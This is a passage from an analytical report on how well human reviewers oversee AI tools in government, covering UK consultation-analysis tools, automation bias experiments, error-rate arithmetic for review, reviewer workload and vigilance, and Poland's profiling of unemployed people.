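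An earlier test checked Consult and two policy advisers against a senior adviser, whose choice of themes counted as correct. The two advisers each labelled 200 answers to three questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that they chose the same themes as the senior adviser 70–73% of the time, while Consult did so 62% of the time. Consult took three minutes and the advisers took six hours. The test was small and gave no credit for partial matches.

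### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

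The Independent Water Commission (2025) explains in its summary of responses that the evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample, but does not give the sample's size there. Checking every response would have left the experts about 1.6 seconds for each. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds per answer, 22 hours would cover roughly 3,400 answers. Many people answered several questions, so this would be a small part of the total.

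Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. The Commission considered 4,146 responses from two campaigns separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. About 96% of all responses came through campaigns, and many of these were answers to ready-made surveys. Checking a sample is sensible for material like this, but the phrase "22 hours to check the results" could easily lead readers to think that someone had looked at every response.

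The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had one. If Consult had matched each group 55% of the time, and the matches were independent, it would still have matched at least one group about 80% of the time. The F1 scores are a better guide. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 with the two groups, which scored 0.74 with each other.

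### How many answers CAT's reviewers should read

CAT's reviewers need to read enough original answers to notice if the list lacks an important theme. DfT built a calculator to suggest how many they should read.

1. The department simulated 200,000 consultations, with different numbers of answers and themes, and with some themes more common than others.
2. In each one, it simulated a person reading a random sample of answers, and recorded whether at least 95% of the themes turned up. It called this "perfect recall".
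3. It fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how the chance of perfect recall depends on the size of the sample and the type of consultation.
4. An official enters the details of a real consultation, including how many themes they expect, and gets the number of answers to read for about 95% confidence.

For a question with 5,000 answers and 15 themes, where each theme appears in at least 5% of answers and no answer has more than five themes, the calculator suggests reading 120 answers.

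A rough calculation supports that number. If 5% of answers mention a theme, the chance that a random sample of 120 answers misses it is 0.95^120, or about 0.2%. With 15 themes that rare, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%.

The department describes the method as Bayesian, meaning that a person starts with an estimate, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. The calculator's number is the prior. If reviewers find themes that CAT missed, they should keep reading until further answers contain no new themes. They revise the estimate by judgement, without calculating a new probability. Reviewers reported spending an average of 96 seconds per answer (160 minutes per 100), about five times the median for checking labels in Pathways to Work.

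The Department for Transport points out that the result depends heavily on the 5% assumption. If 50 of the 5,000 answers (1%) raise a point, there is a 30% chance that a sample of 120 will include none of them. Golden insights are meant to catch such points. Reviewers can check that a golden insight is real by opening the answers it came from, but the sample gives them little chance of noticing one that CAT missed.

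The calculator's result also holds only if the reviewer recognises every theme in the sample. A theme found in 5% of answers would appear about six times in a sample of 120. A reviewer with CAT's list in mind might file all six under an existing theme, particularly if the two themes differ only subtly.

### The case for leaving the labels unchecked

DfT concludes that people should always review the themes, but that formally reviewing the labels can be optional. It has good reasons for this.

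People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share who mention a theme is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. DfT already advises staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", and an error that changes 47% to 45% has no effect on the first wording. Missing a theme can matter much more, because ministers may never hear the argument.

People also disagree about labels, so a second human opinion often replaces one defensible answer with another. Without the tool, a team of experts would be unlikely to read every response with care. In very large consultations, officials sometimes analyse only a sample, whereas CAT processes every response. DfT estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Officials still read original answers when they choose quotations for the report. In Scotland, reviewers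 told Makinson and colleagues that they would like to stop checking every answer, but first wanted more confidence in the labels.

Random errors have little effect on a total, but errors that fall mainly on one group can bias it. The Incubator found that Consult's F1 score was almost the same for disabled people (0.819) and others (0.815). DfT found no meaningful differences between groups on three CAT questions, although its online participants included only seven people with no formal qualifications and 11 aged 70 or over. Both findings support using the tools for consultations.

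DfT's argument that confidence intervals make up for unchecked labels is less convincing. CAT repeatedly draws random samples from the labelled answers and reports how much each theme's share varies. This shows how far the share might differ in another, similar set of answers, but not how many labels are wrong. If CAT labelled every sarcastic answer as support, the mistake would appear in all the samples and the interval could still be narrow.

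Reviewers cannot rely on the model's own probabilities to find doubtful labels. DfT found that the model gave a probability close to 100% to every label tested, even those that people thought were wrong. The department may instead flag answers on which CAT's several LLMs disagree.

Some members of the public may expect more checking than this. *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label for 'Consult'*, by the British innovation charity Nesta, quotes a participant who liked "the constant checking of it". In DfT's research, people were generally satisfied as long as humans wrote the final consultation response. A department that checks only the themes should say so plainly in its report.

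### When a label decides one person's claim

The argument for optional checks depends on officials using the labels to describe a large group. The Scottish results show how the same errors would look if each label decided something for one person. These are three of the ten themes from one question:

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers removed | Reviewers added | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
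| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| D | 61 | 13 | 14 | 62 |

No theme on this question moved more than one place, so Makinson and colleagues conclude that the changes had little effect on the ranking. Themes A and B did swap places, so the most common theme changed, but for most policy purposes it is enough to know that both were far ahead of the rest.

Reviewers corrected 27 errors in the Theme D labels. They removed the label from 13 answers and added it to 14 others, so the total rose only from 61 to 62.

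Suppose a benefits office sorted claims with the same accuracy, and label D entitled a claimant to extra help. If the reviewers were right, the office's forecast of how many people needed help would be nearly perfect, but 13 people would get help they did not qualify for, and 14 who did qualify would get none.

Another problem is that tests can leave out rare categories. When the Incubator for AI tested whether the ranking of themes changed in Pathways to Work, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. This makes sense for a ranking, because a few changed labels can move a rare theme several places. But in a benefits system, a test like this would ignore people with uncommon illnesses.

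Disagreement between people also matters more when they are sorting claims. In a consultation, it hardly matters if one analyst files an answer under "cost" and another under "fairness", but if two officials would put the same claim in different categories, the result depends on who handles it. A tool that agrees with officials as often as they agree with each other would continue that inconsistency, and the office would need clearer rules before it could measure the tool's accuracy properly.

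DWP already uses classifiers on individual cases. Its condition-matching tool can give the department a fair idea of how many claimants report fatigue even if some codes are wrong, but in the invented case of Ruth Allen, a single wrong code contributed to the loss of her claim. An error could do even more harm in the tool that scans DWP's post for signs of vulnerability. If it misses a letter from someone at risk of suicide and needlessly flags another letter, the total number of flags is correct, but the tool has still missed the person at risk.

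An official would have to check every such label, not just a sample, against the source material before it affected the case. The claimant would also need a way to challenge it. Consult has no appeals process because, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains, the tool makes no decisions. That is reasonable for a tool that helps officials write a consultation report, but would not be if its labels settled claims.

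## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output with too little checking. It may partly explain why researchers who could see the labels from the Department for Transport's consultation tool kept nearly all of them. It also fits the invented case of Ruth Allen, in which the official relies on the summary's figure of 200 metres rather than the 50 metres in the consultant's letter.

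That official may never have opened the letter. They may have read the line about 50 metres but assumed that the summary drew on a later test. Or they may have missed the line because they thought they already knew how far Ruth could walk.

### What counts as automation bias

Reviewers can miss mistakes for reasons other than automation bias. If the official would have overlooked the 50 metres even without a summary, the summary did not cause the error. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare how often people go wrong on the same case with and without the faulty output.

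*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, divides automation bias into two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as Ruth's official does. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a clerk who relies on DWP's letter scanner to flag vulnerable claimants might skim an unflagged letter and miss a mention of suicide.

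Anchoring is a closely related bias that can occur without a machine. If a colleague had pencilled "200 metres" on the file, the note could have misled the official just as the summary did.

Complacency means watching a system too little because it usually works. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, describes it as similar to automation bias. But an official can be complacent for a week without causing harm if the tool makes no mistakes. Automation bias occurs only when the tool produces a wrong output and the official neither questions it nor checks it against other information.

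Some people follow a system's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. An official might accept a fraud flag on a foreign claimant but question the same flag on a British one. Reminding this official to be sceptical of the tool might achieve little, because they do not trust it too much in general.

Justified reliance can look like automation bias. If a tool is right 999 times in 1,000 and its mistakes are easy to correct later, an official may reasonably accept its outputs without much checking. About one output in 1,000 will still be wrong, and an auditor who looks only at that case will see an official who approved an obvious error.

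### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing alone

Suppose two officials each review 1,000 outputs from a tool that gets 50 of them wrong. The first corrects exactly those 50, while the second changes 50 correct outputs and leaves the wrong ones alone. Both agree with the tool 95% of the time, but the first ends up with no errors and the second with 100. A third official who approved everything unread would agree with the tool 100% of the time and end up with 50 errors, half as many as the second.

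Frequent agreement with a tool is not enough to show automation bias, because reviewers should usually follow a tool that is usually right. Regulators sometimes overlook this. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses a tool that police in Durham, in northern England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed its recommendations, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. The EDPS also worries that the tool had in effect become the decision-maker. That concern is better founded, since it could apply to an accurate tool as well.

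To tell whether review is working, a department needs both the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*), which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. The tool's error rate is written as *e*.

Before review, a share *e* of the outputs are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of those, which leaves *e*(1 − *c*). They also handle the correct outputs, which make up 1 − *e* of the total, and spoil a share *f* of them. The error rate after review is therefore:

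*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*. That requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that reviewers must repair more outputs than they spoil. Rearranged, the condition is:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

If reviewers catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. With a tool that is wrong more often than that, they reduce the number of errors. With a better tool, they add to it. This is what happens to 10,000 outputs:

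| Tool's error rate | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs that reviewers miss | Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 900 | 450 | 182 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 2.5% |

The Home Office's specialists rejected 9% of summaries in the asylum pilot. If that were the tool's error rate and officials had these catch and false override rates, about 70% as many errors would remain after their review as the tool made. If the department bought a tool with an error rate of 1%, the same officials' review would leave two and a half times as many errors as the tool made. To reduce errors at that level, they would have to wrongly override fewer than about one correct output in 200.

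The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A benefits office might reasonably accept several wrong payments to avoid one wrong refusal, and should then calculate the rates separately for each kind of error. The formula also holds the catch rate fixed when the tool improves. In practice, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which would make the second row of the table worse.

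Calculating *c* or *f* also requires knowing the right answer. That is easy enough when a claimant has typed "asthma". In hiring, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, a developer and an employer may disagree about what a fair result is, so it is unclear which decisions are mistakes. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. Asylum decisions have some of the same difficulty. Officials can check whether a summary left out a second detention, but two competent officials can read the same interview and disagree about whether to believe it.

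### Experiments in which people followed a faulty aid

The classic experiments come from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 student volunteers a simulated flight task. Half had only the instruments. The other half also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The students without the computer did better. According to Aviation Today (2000), the response rate was far lower among students with the computer.

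*Automation*, a report on an experiment with and without such an aid, helps to rule out carelessness as the reason people missed events. Both groups faced the same events, so the task cannot have been harder for the people with the aid, who missed events because it had not alerted them. In the same experiment, the aid modestly improved performance whenever it worked properly. Whether people are better off with an aid like this therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does compared with the small gains the rest of the time.

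These were students using a basic simulator, but a 2023 study in *Radiology*, described by the EDPS, suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with help from an AI system that suggested a category on a standard breast-imaging scale. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced and inexperienced radiologists alike. They could see the image throughout, so access to the source material did not protect them either.

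### Experiments that found no bias, or too much distrust

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people considered a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants gave the algorithm's prediction more weight. Such a difference would have suggested that people defer to machines in particular.

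A second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

The third experiment is the most relevant to government because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence among them. However, they ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Months of news about the scandal may have made the participants unusually wary of algorithms and stereotypes. The result shows that officials can resist these biases,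 but it is weak evidence that they usually do.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as job and loan applicants. The applicants simulated work by adding up numbers for five minutes, and simulated a loan by playing a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back.

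The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well, including a "generic" model that could use gender and nationality and a "fair" model that could not. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair model's advice, and a third had the generic model's advice with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well their chosen applicants had done.

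Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an excessive reluctance to use a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

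The discriminatory advice still affected the professionals' choices. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. A small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the overall pattern, even though most would probably have denied relying on the system.

This is why the Joint Research Centre could summarise one experiment in two quite different ways. Its policy design team, EU Policy Lab (2024), wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and that human oversight might even perpetuate discrimination. Both summaries are accurate. The professionals gave the advice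 little weight, but they gave bad advice no less weight than good advice, and reviewers are useful only if they can discount the bad advice.

The study offers less support for selective adherence than it first seems to. Professionals who preferred men agreed more often with a model biased toward men, but Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's own preferences affected their choices by the same amount with or without AI. Someone who would have chosen the man anyway will appear to follow the model whenever it recommends him.

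### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the experiments made different comparisons. The flight experiments compared people who had an aid with people who did not, while the Dutch experiments compared advice from a machine with advice from a human expert. If officials relied far too heavily on both kinds of advice, the first design would show a bias and the second would not. The Dutch result helps establish whether people defer more to machines than to human experts. A department that wants to know whether an AI summary will make its officials miss things needs to compare them with officials who have no summary.

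The tasks also differ. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will rely on a system too much or too little. In the simulator, the computer monitored the instruments so that the students did not have to. In the hiring experiment, one screen showed all six of an applicant's characteristics, and most people have opinions about whom they would hire. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, some of the professionals said they were happy for AI to analyse data but doubted that it could judge an applicant's softer qualities.

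On this reasoning, an official is more likely to defer to a summary of a 50-page interview than to a score for a person they have just met. The summary replaces tedious work, and the official has no opinion of their own before doing it. Earlier studies have also linked over-reliance to time pressure and complexity, which supports the same conclusion. But this is an inference from other tasks, and none of these experiments tested it on government case files.

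Participants also differed in how much they knew about the systems' faults. The Joint Research Centre warned its professionals about the generic model, and news coverage had in effect warned the Dutch civil servants. Officials using a new tool are more likely to have heard about the time it will save than about its faults.

Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the American public and found that the military group was less susceptible to the bias and had better calibrated views of AI. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI. But people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the training contributed.

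The same paper found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. In terms of the formula, raising the catch rate does not automatically lower the false override rate, and a blunt warning could easily raise both. Suppose a manager tells staff not to trust a tool that is wrong 9% of the time. Their catch rate rises from 50% to 60%, but their added suspicion doubles their false override rate from 2% to 4%. The error rate after review rises from 6.3% to 7.2%, yet the manager would see more overrides and might well think the warning had worked.

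*Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. But if managers question only overrides, accountability will make officials agree with the system more often. The EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

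### When the output is fluent text

Most of these experiments used scores, alerts or recommendations. Text from a language model gives reviewers less to go on, because a fluent sentence lacks the explicit sign of uncertainty that a score of 80% provides.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites research showing that people tend to judge text true if it is easy to process. It also cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it was labeled AI-generated, regardless of whether it was true or who had actually written it. So an official who reads a well-written summary labeled "AI-generated" may feel inclined both to believe it and to doubt it, and neither inclination depends on whether the summary is right. If the label has any effect on reviewers, they will probably catch more errors but also doubt more correct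 statements.

Naito reports that attempts to reduce automation bias by giving officials explanations to assess have often failed. This is not surprising for language models, because an explanation is additional fluent text that someone has to check.

According to figures Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two major computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. This shows that reviewers catch few of these errors, even though anyone can check a reference by looking up its title. The Home Office's apparently non-existent country note on Morocco could be checked the same way. The conference figures do not show automation bias, because the reviewers may not have known that AI was involved, and many academics do not look up references at all.

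### IPIC: one click to accept, a reason to reject

Even a reviewer with good judgement may accept a wrong recommendation if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Critics say this is the case with Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool that recommends people for immigration enforcement action. IPIC applies fixed rules to Home Office records and uses no machine learning, but a caseworker can defer to a rule as easily as to a model.

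The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals after a year of freedom of information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reported that officials had to give an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted one. It asked what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations when that was so much less work.

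The manuals broadly support this, although the extra work is smaller than it sounds. In its later complaint to the ICO, Privacy International (2025) describes the screens used for cases that the Home Office is preparing for removal from the UK. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must pick an answer from a drop-down menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office redacted all the options except "reason not listed". A written explanation is optional. Caseworkers must also choose a reason from a menu to put a recommendation on hold, but they don't have to give one to accept it.

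To reject a recommendation, a caseworker chooses a reason from a menu, which takes a few seconds, and then updates the department's other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again, which probably takes longer. Accepting also creates work, because the Home Office told the ICO that nothing happens to the person until staff add the action to the main casework systems. Under the manual for one kind of immigration bail condition, caseworkers must likewise set up the condition themselves. Rejecting a case may therefore be quicker overall, but the caseworker has to justify the disagreement on the record as soon as they disagree.

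Caseworkers in removal cases also have less time to change an acceptance (five days) than a rejection (20 days). In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), Privacy International counts this as another "design nudge" towards accepting. That is debatable, because a caseworker who knows that a rejection is easy to undo might be more willing to make one. The stronger objection is that caseworkers have a quarter as long to notice a wrong acceptance as a wrong rejection, even though the wrong acceptance is the mistake that could contribute to someone's detention or removal.

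The Home Office disputes that its staff simply approve what IPIC recommends. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one of Privacy International's information requests, the department is reported as saying that IPIC only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. The removals manual also tells caseworkers to look at information on matters such as family, vulnerability and barriers to removal, and to consult other case records before deciding. According to the manual, the department collects reasons for rejection to help find problems in the rules or the data.

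Some information about acceptances would serve that purpose better. Reasons for rejection show only the faults that caseworkers noticed, not the wrong recommendations they accepted, which are the ones automation bias would produce. The instructions to caseworkers also vary. In cases where an application under the EU Settlement Scheme had failed, Privacy International found no guidance on what caseworkers should consider when first accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The manual told them to review the records only if they wanted to change a decision they had already made.

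The ICO accepted the department's account, including its statement that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But the ruling was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and the ICO did not examine how caseworkers used the tool. Privacy International points out that the department told the ICO that IPIC does not involve profiling, although the department's own data protection assessment accepts that it does. The group filed its separate data protection complaint on 18 August 2025. In its press release, lawyers whose clients the tool had affected say that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. The screen has no prompt for reasons when an official accepts a recommendation, so their absence does not show whether the official had any.

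Some wrong recommendations would get past even an attentive caseworker. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office's records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC applies its rules correctly to a false record, a caseworker who checks the recommendation against the same record will find no discrepancy. The caseworker misses the error for lack of independent evidence, not because of automation bias. Requiring a written reason for each acceptance would not help, because the caseworker would base it on the same false record.

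Managers can already produce reports of all activity in IPIC over a given period, but these alone would not show whether the menu affects decisions. The Home Office could find out by requiring a random half of its caseworkers to give a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting. If they then rejected more cases than their colleagues did, the department would know that the present design discourages disagreement. Someone would still have to check how many of the additional rejections were right.

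## Reviewer workload: volume, time and rare errors

Even reviewers with no automation bias need time, and they usually have more of it in a pilot than in a national service. Home Office specialists checked every summary in the asylum pilot, but only about 0.3% in the live service.

### How many reviewers a tool needs

Suppose a tool produces a million outputs a year, and a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year after leave, sickness and training. Multiplying the outputs by the time each review takes, then dividing by 1,600 hours, gives the number of reviewers:

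| Time per output | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds, the median for labels in Pathways to Work | 5,278 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 33,333 | 21 |
| 10 minutes, roughly enough to read a six-page letter | 166,667 | 104 |
| 15 minutes | 250,000 | 156 |

A pilot with 500 outputs would need 125 hours of review at 15 minutes each, which is about a month's work for one person. A small team can manage that, so the pilot may go well before anyone has planned how to find the other 155 reviewers needed for full-scale use. Some tools also handle far more than a million items. DWP's software scans two million messages each month, and it would take 500 people to read them all at two minutes each. Britain's ethics framework already accepts that people can't check every reply from a chatbot.

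Savings targets push review time down because each minute of review reduces the saving. If a tool saves an official 12 minutes per case, a two-minute review leaves a saving of ten minutes, but a 15-minute review makes the process three minutes slower. A department that has promised savings therefore has a reason to settle on two minutes, whatever the documents require. If the caseload then grows by half and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time per case falls to 80 seconds, even if nobody decides to weaken the review.

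Quotas do the most damage when some cases need much more time than others. A reviewer who must clear 225 cases in a 7.5-hour day has an average of two minutes per case. If a tenth of the cases need 15 minutes and get it, only 33 seconds remain for each of the others. It is easier to meet the quota by rushing the difficult cases. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, because questioning the system seems more trouble to an official than it is worth.

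### Attention falls during a long watch

Reviewers who are given more hours may still become less alert. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He later had people watch for brief, occasional signals in a laboratory, and they detected fewer after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

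*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. So an email from a manager asking reviewers to take more care would probably do little. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such breaks would take about a tenth of the working day, so an office that needed 21 reviewers without them would need 23.

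Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed. People may become worse at telling a signal from background noise, they may want more evidence before they report one, or their attention may drift. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports the second explanation. People seem to start by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A reviewer who has just read 200 accurate summaries might let a doubtful sentence pass for the same reason.

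These experiments mostly used signals that soon vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A consultant's letter also stays in view. The research therefore applies most directly to a human on the loop, who watches a stream of outputs that take effect unless someone stops them. An official who opens one file at a time has more chance to recover from a lapse.

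### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Studies of people searching images for a target come closer to an official's work. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

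*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which targets were fairly common (40–60%) and searches in which they were rare (1–30%, usually 2–5%). When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items just as well, but they were more inclined to answer that no target was there. The average shift was large, though smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated it. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

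Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded, in the title of their paper, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, more time per file helps only if reviewers keep their attention on the file.

Findings from searching X-rays for weapons may not apply fully to checking summaries for wrong sentences, because the tasks differ. Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Officials rarely get such feedback, so they may be less affected. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect reverses, and as true examples become rare, people start to count borderline ones. Reviewers of a very accurate classifier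 could similarly begin to "correct" defensible labels, which would raise their false override rate.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only a short burst of searches with many targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. An office could imitate this by giving reviewers batches of old cases with known errors, but it would have to count the correct outputs they wrongly changed as well as the errors they caught.

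### Why a better tool can mean weaker review

When DWP replaced its condition-matching tool, the share of wrong codes fell from about two in three to about one in twelve. That is a great improvement for claimants, but an agent who used to expect mistakes now has good reason to expect the code to be right. Research on rare targets suggests that this agent is now more likely to miss any given wrong code.

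Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 9% to 1%, and its reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 30% because errors have become rare. In 10,000 outputs, the reviewers used to miss 450 of 900 errors and now miss 70 of 100. People are much safer with the better tool, but the review adds less to their safety. A department that relied on a catch rate measured in a pilot of the older version would overestimate the share of remaining errors its reviewers catch.

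Reviewers who challenge less also override fewer correct outputs. If their false override rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, they override about 50 correct outputs instead of about 200. Adding the 70 missed errors gives about 120 mistakes, compared with about 250 at their old catch and false override rates. Becoming less suspicious of a better tool is therefore sensible if every mistake does equal harm, but dangerous if the missed errors are wrongful refusals and the needless overrides only delay a payment.

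The errors that remain after an upgrade may also be harder to spot. It is easy to see that a summary has confused chronic fatigue with renal failure, but noticing that it has left out the words "on a good day" takes careful reading.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014, Poland introduced a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The system scored answers to 24 questions, 16 of which a job centre counsellor filled in during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people were in the third profile, which gave them access to almost no help. Counsellors could change the profile the software assigned.

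They did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a labour ministry figure cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a consistent figure of just under one in 100. Both figures cover the system's early period, and the share over a longer period may have been higher, though still below 4%.

The counsellors could override the system, and 49.3% of them had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about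 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the 0.58% figure is not a reliable sign that the system worked well or that staff were content with it.

The figure also doesn't prove that counsellors always accepted the computer's result, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. Their earlier article describes one counsellor who entered "too much competition" for people whom employers rejected for having no address, because homelessness was not among the 22 permitted reasons for finding it hard to take up work. It also describes the tactic of making sure that a homeless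 person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. When a counsellor overrules the software by choosing answers that produce a particular profile, the records show agreement.

This hidden discretion was a poor substitute for review. A counsellor could use it to help an unemployed person or to give up on them. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

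A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected by overriding the system. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, overrides in 0.58% of cases could have corrected at most about one in nine of the errors, but if only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected all of them.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This usefully corrects accounts that blame only the reviewer's psychology, because a ministry can change a caseload or a warning message more easily than how people think. Poland instead decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after its constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use.

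### Sending people only the doubtful cases

When people can't review every output, the usual answer is to have them review only some. In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that AI systems should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

If a tool produces a million outputs a year and sends only the least certain 5% to reviewers, the office needs eight people to spend 15 minutes on each, instead of the 156 it would need to review every output this way. The reviewers should also be more alert, because errors will be more common in what they see.

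But this works only if the tool assigns low confidence to its wrong outputs. Suppose 30,000 of the million outputs (3%) are wrong, and 12,000 of those are among the 50,000 that go to reviewers. Nearly one in four of the outputs they review is then wrong. If they catch 80% of these errors, they correct 9,600, and their manager sees a high catch rate. The other 18,000 errors are in outputs to which the tool assigned high confidence, so they take effect without review. Reviewers therefore catch only 32% of all errors.

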